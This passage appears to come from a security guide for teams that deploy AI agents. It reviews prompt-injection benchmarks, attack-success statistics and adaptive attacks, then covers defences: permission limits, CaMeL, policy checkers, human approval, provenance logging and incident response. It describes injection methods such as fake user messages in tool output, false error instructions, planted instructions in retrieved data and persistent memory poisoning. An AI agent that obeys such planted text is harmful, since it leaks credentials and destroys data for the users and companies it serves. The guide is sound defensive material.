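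MCP Security Bench shows the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the lowest average attack success rate (19.7%), but it completed only 34.1% of its tasks under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest attack success rate (60.9%) and completed 86.4%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because the attacker's task also requires skill with tools. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern well. It completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, but its attack success rate was 37.2%. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. A low attack success rate can mean that the agent lacked the skill to carry out the attacker's task, but the team has to check whether that is the reason.

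The simplest check is to ask the agent, as its user, to perform the attacker's action on disposable data. If the agent can't delete a record when its user asks, its failure to delete one for an attacker isn't evidence that it resists attacks. The team can also record how far each attack got. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that WASP, a 2025 benchmark of web agents, counts partial progress separately from reaching the attacker's goal. An agent that often starts to follow an attacker's instructions but seldom finishes could become dangerous with the next model upgrade.

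### How many attempts are enough

An attacker can file more than one ticket, so an attack that works 1% of the time can still be likely to succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Suppose the team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so the team can put the upper bound at about 1%, with 95% confidence. Zero successes in n independent runs give an upper bound of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level, so lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no successes.

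An agent that resists every attack in 300 test runs could still have a true attack success rate of just under 1%, which would give an attacker who tries 100 times a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations fail when the runs aren't independent. Suppose the team's 300 runs consist of three attack paths, 20 wordings for each path and five repetitions of each wording. The repetitions show how consistently the agent handles one wording, but not much about how it would handle a new one. The team has effectively tested 60 wordings, so the upper bound is about 5%. For any single path it has tested 20, which gives a bound of about 14%. Both figures also assume that the team's wordings are a fair sample of what attackers would try, which is doubtful.

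The independence assumption also fails when some attack paths are much easier than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%. A likely reason is that early attempts succeeded on the easy cases, leaving later attempts with mostly hard ones.

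Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 show how much an average can leave out. Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Type of agent | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

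The success rates per attempt are almost identical, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the screen scenarios. That scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes against the screen agent, at a rate of about 7.5%. A company whose agent resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average, and most others face a lower one. The team should therefore report results for each attack path as well as the total.

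In a real attack, earlier attempts can also affect whether later ones succeed. An attacker who learns from failures may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and a company that notices ten strange tickets may block the sender before the eleventh.

### MCP Security Bench

MCP Security Bench, published in October 2025, tests what happens when an agent connects to a malicious tool server. Zhang and colleagues collected 304 legitimate tools from a public platform and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. They combined these with 65 user tasks, such as finding a national park or summarising research papers, and six attacker goals, such as changing stored data. This produced about 2,000 attacks of 12 types. The agents called real tools, and the researchers then checked the workspace to see whether the attack had worked.

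The average attack success rate was 40.35%. The table gives eight of the twelve attack types, with averages and ranges across the ten models.

| What the attacker does | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Has a tool ask for information it doesn't need | 76.5% | 36% to 99% |
| Puts an instruction in a tool's description and a fake user message in its response | 56.1% | 22% to 95% |
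| Has one tool refer the agent to a second, which asks for unneeded information | 53.8% | 9% to 94% |
| Puts a fake user message in a tool's response | 45.7% | 0.3% to 92% |
| Returns a false error with instructions for fixing it | 39.2% | 1% to 85% |
| Puts an instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 0% to 67% |
| Plants an instruction in data that an honest tool retrieves | 20.0% | 0% to 75% |
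| Gives a tool a name like a legitimate one's and has it return a false error | 14.6% | 0% to 35% |

The type of attack that succeeds most often can also be one of the least harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the tool requests the name of the language model the agent runs on, and the attack succeeds if the agent provides it. Obtaining a password this way would do far more damage, but an agent might be less likely to supply one.

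The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5 almost never obeyed a fake user message (0.3%) but supplied unneeded information in 99% of the attacks that sought it. A company could not predict one result from the other, so it has to test its agent against the kinds of attack the agent faces.

Zhang and colleagues also report that combined attacks succeed more often than the individual attacks, but their averages show this only for the two combinations that begin with an instruction in a tool's description. Other combinations succeeded less often than one of their component attacks did alone. For example, returning a false error worked 39.2% of the time alone but only 14.6% when the agent first had to choose a tool with a misleading name, probably because it often chose the legitimate tool.

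Only one of the twelve types, planted instructions in retrieved data, is tool-data poisoning in the ATLAS sense. In the others, the attacker controls at least one tool. There is also little evidence on poisoned data, since every model's attack success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per model. Five models had no successful attacks of this type, but zero successes in 20 runs still leaves an upper bound of about 14% on the true rate.

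The benchmark's completion rates for user tasks may also be too high, because it counts a task as complete if the agent called the necessary tools, without checking that the answer was right.

### Why scores from different benchmarks don't match

Much of this work builds on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents perform realistic tasks with untrusted data. It separates the user's task from the attacker's goal, so researchers can measure both in the same run. *NetInjectBench* (2026) calls AgentDojo influential but points to newer tests with more open-ended tasks. Anthropic reports that its models have reached the top of most public benchmarks, so a good AgentDojo score no longer distinguishes the best models from one another.

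Benchmarks also disagree about what an attack success is:

| Test | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | The workspace contains the change that the attacker wanted |
| *INFUSE* | A judge model, or separately an automatic check, finds that the attack compromised the run |
| Dziemian and colleagues | In most scenarios, the agent takes the harmful action and the final reply conceals it |
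| *NetInjectBench* | The agent runs a network-management tool that only untrusted text has authorised |
| Gray Swan's benchmark in recent system cards | At least one of up to 15 attempts works |

These definitions can give very different scores for the same behaviour. If an agent deletes a customer record and then tells the user, a check of the system's state would count the attack as a success, but a test that requires concealment would not. If the agent tries to delete the record and a permission blocks it, the state check would find no compromise, but a judge model that reads the transcript might count one. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how success was defined, how many attempts were made and which safeguards were in use.

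### Results in recent system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI have retired older injection tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum. Both now use attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, which followed the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Anthropic's card for Opus 5 (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's card for Astra (1,810 attacks) |
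|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two cards. OpenAI's set includes attacks from a later competition, which may have been harder. Anthropic tested Claude without its additional safeguards, while OpenAI left Astra's on. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would therefore exaggerate or understate the difference between them by an unknown amount.

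Astra looks better on OpenAI's internal test, where it resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. This is an average per attempt, so an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The test is also less informative than an outside one would be, because OpenAI based it on GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and used the same approach to train the model.

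Gray Swan has since published its own comparison of models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of compromise across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it also develops tests with companies whose models it rates.

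A model's score also depends on the kind of agent that uses it, so a coding result may not hold when the model operates a desktop. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. When it operated a screen with extended thinking and no safeguards, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%.

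Injection results are a poor guide to how an agent will respond to an attacker who has stolen a login and gives orders as the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A team that worries about stolen accounts should therefore also test how its agent responds to harmful requests from the user.

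### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, the team uses the same list of attacks every time. This takes little effort and makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent. But a developer can adjust a defence until it blocks everything on the list, and it may still fail against the new texts that real attackers write.

In an adaptive test, the attacker takes the defence into account, sees how each attempt fails and changes the next one. The attacker can be a person, a search program or another model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained its attacker for this purpose because common tests had become too easy for its latest models and existing methods of attacking them didn't scale.

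A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. The researchers gave the attackers ample computing power and used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed or which defence is best.

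Some later results are much better. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 environments. No attack succeeded with safeguards that together check incoming text and outgoing tool calls. Attempts in the same environment aren't independent, so the cautious calculation uses 129 cases instead of 1,290, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate.

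This doesn't overturn the finding of Nasr and colleagues, because Anthropic designed the browser test and limited the number of attempts. In the coding test, Shade had learned from attacks on earlier models, so it hadn't fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic was also still preparing a bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly. But Anthropic's adaptive tests are harsher than real life in one respect, since most attackers can't practise on the exact tasks an agent will perform, and repeated attempts may give them away.

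A company can run a small adaptive test without training an attacker. It gives someone who knows the agent's defences a set amount of time, say a day, for each attack path and lets them revise every failed attempt. The tester records the number of attempts and successes, because one success in five attempts is much more worrying than one in 500. The company adds every attack that works to the fixed list for later tests.

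Dziemian and colleagues have published the environment from their competition, and a team can run its own attacks in it. They also released 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model. None of these worked on any of the closed models in the study, so an agent built on a closed model will probably resist them, and the team learns little if it does.

### Retesting after a change

The team should rerun the fixed list of attacks whenever it changes the model, a tool, the agent's instructions or a safeguard. When it adds a tool, it should also add attacks for that tool, but it still needs to rerun the old ones because the new tool's description could affect how the agent uses its other tools.

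A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5. The two models were almost equally robust in coding. According to thezvi, OpenAI had to adjust how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

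Changing a setting can affect how often attacks succeed as much as changing the model. Extended thinking reduced the success rate of coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0%, but raised the success rate of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%.

A small difference between two test results may be due to chance. If attackers succeed in 2 of 300 runs before a change and 5 of 300 after it, a rise at least that large would happen more than one time in five even if the change had no effect. In one of Anthropic's tests, the measured attack success rate on Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with a safeguard switched on, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts. The team can run more attempts before it blames the change, but it should investigate any new success by an attack that could destroy data or leak a working key.

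The team also has to test on a schedule, because a model can change even if the company using it does nothing. OpenAI notes in its system card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the company can use it and test its replacement before switching.

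## Choosing controls and responding to an attack

When a test ends with a deleted customer record, the team usually has several ways to close the attack path. It could take away the agent's permission to delete, keep outsiders' text out of the agent's input whenever it has that permission, check each call in a separate program, ask a person to approve deletions, or rely on filters and the model's training. It makes sense to consider these options in that order because the first three can work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, while the last two depend on a person or a model detecting that something is wrong.

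### Remove authority the task doesn't need

ATLAS lists three mitigations for agent permissions. An agent that serves many people, or has more rights than a normal user, should get only the permissions its tasks require (M0026). An agent that acts for one person should never have rights that the person lacks, and the company should close the agent's account once nobody needs it (M0027). A tool that several agents share should use the permissions of the agent calling it (M0028). For example, if the finance and support agents share a document search, the search should return payroll files only to the finance agent.

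Segmentation (M0032) puts boundaries around the tools and data that remain. MITRE lists containers, sandboxes for running code and limits on how often an agent can call a tool. If a web page fools a coding agent into running a script, a sandbox can limit the damage to the files inside it and restrict where the script can send data.

Limits on an agent's access are most useful against credential theft and data destruction, because an agent can't disclose a password it can't read or delete records with a read-only account. They don't prevent misuse of the permissions a task requires. For example, a support agent has to send email, so an attacker may still get it to send one it shouldn't.

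The main drawback of restricting an agent is the upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. When legitimate work keeps failing, staff may widen the permissions. A team can avoid some of these failures by checking which permissions the agent has used over the past few months before removing any, and by running rare jobs under a different account.

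### Keep untrusted text away from consequential actions

The support agent has to read tickets and update customer records, so permission limits alone still leave a way for text in a ticket to affect those records. ATLAS recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data enters the context (M0030), either by blocking automatic calls or by asking the user to confirm them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates this approach to a 1977 security model by K. J. Biba, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data is no longer allowed to change trustworthy data.

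Applied strictly, this rule would make the support agent useless, because nearly every task starts with a customer's ticket. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a looser version that lets an agent process untrusted data but blocks specific dangerous uses of it.

Another solution is to split the work between two models, so that the only one with tools never reads the ticket. Willison proposed this design and called it the dual LLM pattern. The model with tools still needs some information from the ticket, such as a product name, which an attacker can tamper with. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds strict rules for how the system can use such values.

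### A request through CaMeL

Suppose an employee types, "Send the customer in ticket 4417 the guide she asks for." The customer is an attacker, and her ticket contains hidden instructions to send her the administrators' guide, which includes passwords, and then delete the ticket. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts the name of the guide, looks up the guide and emails it to the customer.
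2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the first step. It labels the ticket's text with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the name of the guide. The hidden instructions fool it, so it returns "administrators' guide".
4. The interpreter looks up that guide, whose label allows only staff to read it. It also records that a customer's text determined which guide it fetched.
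5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. The customer isn't on the staff, so it blocks the email or asks the employee what to do.

The attack also fails to delete the ticket, because the program has no deletion step and the second model can't add one. Parameterised queries protect databases similarly. But the attacker can still influence which guide the second model names. If that model had named the wrong customer guide, CaMeL would have sent it.

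CaMeL's developers tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and Narisetty and colleagues report the results. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a company that pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much.

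CaMeL's developers showed that it can still leak private information indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error. The labels also have to be right from the start. Designs like CaMeL generally trust whatever the user types, so an employee who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives that text the employee's authority. FIDES, another system that labels data, treats an item as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

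In some tasks, an agent has to decide what to do based on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user for approval, so its security then depends on how carefully people read the requests.

### Why CaMeL can't make false data true

Suppose an attacker has planted a false bank account number in a document, and a customer asks where to send a payment. The planning model writes a program that searches the documents, extracts the account number and replies. The interpreter runs every step, and the customer receives the false number. CaMeL has no instruction to block because the attacker supplied only a false fact.

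Accepting payment details only from documents that the finance department has approved would help, but somebody in finance can still enter a wrong number or approve a forged letter. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded text-only harms, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. The company therefore still has to check payment details against a second source that the attacker couldn't have changed.

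### Check each call outside the model

Adopting CaMeL requires rewriting the agent. A policy checker is easier to add because it sits between an existing agent and its tools and applies fixed rules to each call. For example, it might let the support agent email only the customer who filed the open ticket.

ATLAS covers such checks under guardrails (M0020) and input and output validation (M0033), which MITRE says should happen outside the agent. Validation can also apply to what a tool returns. If a parcel-tracking tool should return only a date, the checker can reject a response that contains anything else, including a planted instruction.

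A program that checks an agent's tool calls against rules is a kind of reference monitor, a long-established idea in computer security. It has to check every call, the agent must not be able to alter it, and it should be small enough to verify. A monitor that checks only the email tool fails the first requirement if the agent can also send email from a command shell.

Progent is a policy checker that can run as a proxy, so the agent doesn't have to be changed. Its developers report that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added an attack designed to get past Progent. The table gives averages over three applications and three runs.

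| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The averages include an office application in which no attack worked even without a defence. With that application excluded, Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from about 39% to 6%. The adapted attack may have succeeded less often because its milder wording was also less likely to persuade the agent, so the result doesn't show that Progent would withstand a stronger adapted attack. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind, and their study hasn't been peer reviewed.

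With Progent, the agent in this test completed 40% fewer tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls, because Progent uses a model to write its rules and update them as the agent works. Writing fixed rules by hand would avoid the extra calls and keep planted text from influencing the rules, but staff would have to update them whenever the agent's work changed.

Progent's rules also don't check where a call's arguments came from, so a rule that allows emails to the customer would permit one containing a password from an old guide. *CARI* (2026) describes two other systems that examine proposed actions more closely. VIGIL validates an action before it takes effect, and AttriGuard tries to determine whether untrusted content caused it.

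*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents by default block any instruction that comes from outside data. If the agent needs to change its plan, for instance to install a new library, it submits the change in a fixed format to a judge model. This makes the agent more flexible than one that must follow its original program, but the judge can make mistakes.

Commercial products also use models to check tool calls. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch, which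 a fixed rule would have caught only if someone had written one for it.

The classifier also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic improved it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear, and recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

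### Ask a person about rare, irreversible actions

Human approval (M0029) can stop an action that the rules allow, because a person may have information that the program lacks. A manager who sees a request to delete 50,000 customer records probably knows whether anyone asked for the deletion.

However, people seldom refuse. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which most of the paid testers approved a dangerous command. The testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that approving becomes a habit.

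Users also avoid the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have created a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks.

These findings support asking users to approve fewer actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous. But users can at least understand what they are approving when they review a plan, which is often not true of a single command in the middle of a long session.

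Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so asking for approval less often isn't enough to make it reliable. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and the owner of a live database might be more careful. As with payments, the approval request should show details taken from the call itself, such as the number of records it would delete.

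Asking a person to approve every command adds little to an automatic check. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted people constantly.

It is better to let rules handle routine calls and require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo. MITRE recommends matching oversight to the consequences of an action, with several approvers for the most serious ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. If the support agent requests approval twice a week instead of 60 times a day, a second person can examine each request.

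Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is a weak control against theft and false data. A document search looks harmless even when it is about to return a password, and the approver may accept the same false account number that the agent did.

### Filter content and train the model to resist

A filter checks text before it reaches the model or before a reply goes out. It can remove recognisable passwords and suspected injections. Developers can also use spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. They can go further by training the model to separate the two. StruQ, for example, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only instructions in the first.

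A company that uses somebody else's model may not be able to add such training. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that StruQ requires retraining the model and modifying its interface, which is difficult with a closed model. The company can instead choose a model that already resists injections well and add its own filters.

Filters block some legitimate text. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous message" in a ticket is probably correcting a mistake, but a crude filter might flag it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, which researchers use to measure this problem. When a tool result looks suspicious, Claude Code's screening adds a warning to the context instead of blocking the result. A false alarm then does little harm, but a real attack still reaches the model.

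Filters also miss attacks, and a filter with good test scores can still miss many. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends treating the model as only semi-trusted.

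Even so, filters and training are worth having because they leave fewer attacks for the other controls to stop, though they are a poor reason to give an agent more permissions.

### The controls side by side

The table compares the main ATLAS controls. Its descriptions are judgements based on how each control works. "No link" means the July 2026 ATLAS file doesn't link the mitigation to that technique.

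| Control | Credential harvesting (T0098) | Tool-data poisoning (T0099) | Agent clickbait (T0100) | Destructive tool invocation (T0101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits (M0026–M0028) | Put fewer secrets within reach; no link | Keep agents from writing false records; no link | Limit the damage; no link | Limit the damage; linked |
| Segmentation (M0032) | Keeps secrets away from exposed tools; linked | Keeps outside text out of sensitive searches; no link | Keeps web pages away from the shell; no link | Confines the damage; no link |
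| Limits on tool calls after untrusted data (M0030) | Block searches that planted text prompts; no link | Stop planted instructions but not false facts; no link | Block risky clicks and some ordinary browsing; no link | Block deletions that planted text prompts; linked |
| Input and output validation (M0033) | Removes secrets it recognises; no link | Rejects malformed data but not plausible lies; no link | Checks the format of actions but not the page's honesty; no link | Rejects calls that are too broad; no link |
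| Human approval (M0029) | Little help, since searches look harmless; no link | Little help if the approver believes the data; no link | Can catch payments and downloads; no link | Can catch rare, large deletions; linked |
| Guardrails (M0020) | Remove secrets they recognise; no link | Catch some planted instructions; linked | Catch some deceptive pages and clicks; linked | Block listed commands; no link |
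| Logging (M0024) | Shows which secrets the agent read; no link | Shows which entry it retrieved; no link | Shows which page it visited; no link | Shows which call did the damage; linked |

Each technique has at least one linked control, but 21 of the 28 cells have no link. Many of these gaps seem to come from how MITRE maintains the catalogue. In its February 2026 report on OpenClaw, MITRE recommended permission limits against credential harvesting and guardrails against data destruction, but neither appears as a link in the July file.

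The guardrails row also combines controls of very different strength. MITRE counts both a fixed list of permitted actions and a judge model as guardrails, though only the judge model's decision can be changed by persuasive text. A team that reports "M0020 in place" should therefore specify which kind it uses.

### Log what the agent read before each call

An ordinary log might show that the support agent deleted a customer record at 2:07 p.m. using a valid service account. To find out why, an investigator also needs to know what was in the context. The program can give every item there an identifier, including messages, retrieved passages, web pages and memories, and save a copy with its source. The record of each call should then include:

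- the agent, the user and the session;
- the tool, its arguments and the account it used, but not the key itself;
- the identifiers of everything in the context when the model generated the call;
- the result, and the decision of any checker or approver.

Suppose the record of the deletion lists an employee's request, two help articles and ticket 4417. The ticket is the only text from an outsider, so the investigator reads it first. The investigator then searches for the ticket's identifier, which finds every other call an agent made with the ticket in its context.

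The log shows what came before the call, which may not be what caused it. To test whether the ticket caused it, the team can replay the context on a copy of the system several times with the ticket and several times without it. If the agent deletes the record only when the ticket is present, the ticket is probably responsible.

A planted instruction can take effect during a later request, so the log has to cover the whole context, not just the latest tool result. When an agent writes a summary or a memory, the program should also save the identifiers of the texts it drew on. Otherwise, investigators won't be able to trace an instruction from the summary or memory back to its source. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web content, users' commands and the output of add-ons in its memory in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates.

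Such logs take up storage and contain whatever secrets and personal data the agent read, so the company has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them. The agent's own accounts should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

### Why restarting first can repeat the attack

Many people's first reaction to an agent that behaves strangely is to restart it, but this usually leaves the planted text in a ticket, a shared document or the agent's memory. The agent can read that text again and resume the attack. Restarting also clears the current context, which may destroy evidence.

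HiddenLayer's researchers demonstrated a lasting attack of this kind on OpenClaw. According to MITRE, a malicious web page led the agent to run a script that added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. Restarting the agent would have reloaded those prompts.

In another exercise in MITRE's catalogue, a researcher hid a prompt in a Google Doc and shared it with a ChatGPT user. When the user referred to the document, ChatGPT saved false memories that affected later chats. Deleting the document alone would have left those memories in place, and if the user had deleted only the memories, referring to the document again could have brought them back.

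MITRE recommends building an agent's container from a clean image before each run. This removes anything the attacker changed inside the container, but not a poisoned ticket or a memory stored elsewhere.

### What to do, in order

1. Stop the agent. Pause it instead of shutting it down if the system allows this, because the running program may contain evidence. Turn off its schedules and triggers too, or an agent that responds to incoming email will start again with the next message.
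2. Preserve the logs. Copy the transcripts, tool records, memory and settings to a place the agent can't reach, and take a copy of the machine.
3. Cut the agent's access. Disable its accounts, tokens and sessions, including any that it uses to call other agents.
4. Find the entry content. Start with the harmful call and work back through the context to text that an outsider could have written. If there is none, look for a stolen login, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake.
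5. Check memory and other agents. Search for everything the agent wrote after reading the entry content, and for every other agent that read either the content or what the first agent wrote.
6. Restore the system. Remove the poisoned content and all its copies first. Then rebuild the agent from a clean image, recover lost data from backups and issue new, narrower credentials.
7. Retest before reconnecting the agent. Run the original attack on an isolated copy, in several wordings and from new sessions.

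The order of response steps can change in an emergency. If a key has leaked, the team should revoke it first. If the agent is still deleting records and nobody can find its stop switch, disabling its database account may be the quickest way to limit the damage.

Stopping the agent also interrupts legitimate work, so a manager may be tempted to wait for proof of an attack. The support company can make it easier to stop the agent by planning in advance how staff will answer tickets by hand. It could also keep a reduced version of the agent that searches approved help articles but can't read tickets, send email or change records. This version needs its own account and memory, since sharing them with the stopped agent could bring the attack back.

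During restoration, the team should compare the agent's settings with an approved copy. In one of the OpenClaw exercises, an attacker who had taken control could turn off the requirement for user confirmation. If nobody noticed that change, the agent would be less safe than before the attack, even with clean data and new keys.

The retest should check which control stopped the attack. If the model refused but the agent could still have deleted the record, a differently worded attack may succeed. The team should then send the delete request directly, using the agent's new credentials, and confirm that the database rejects it.
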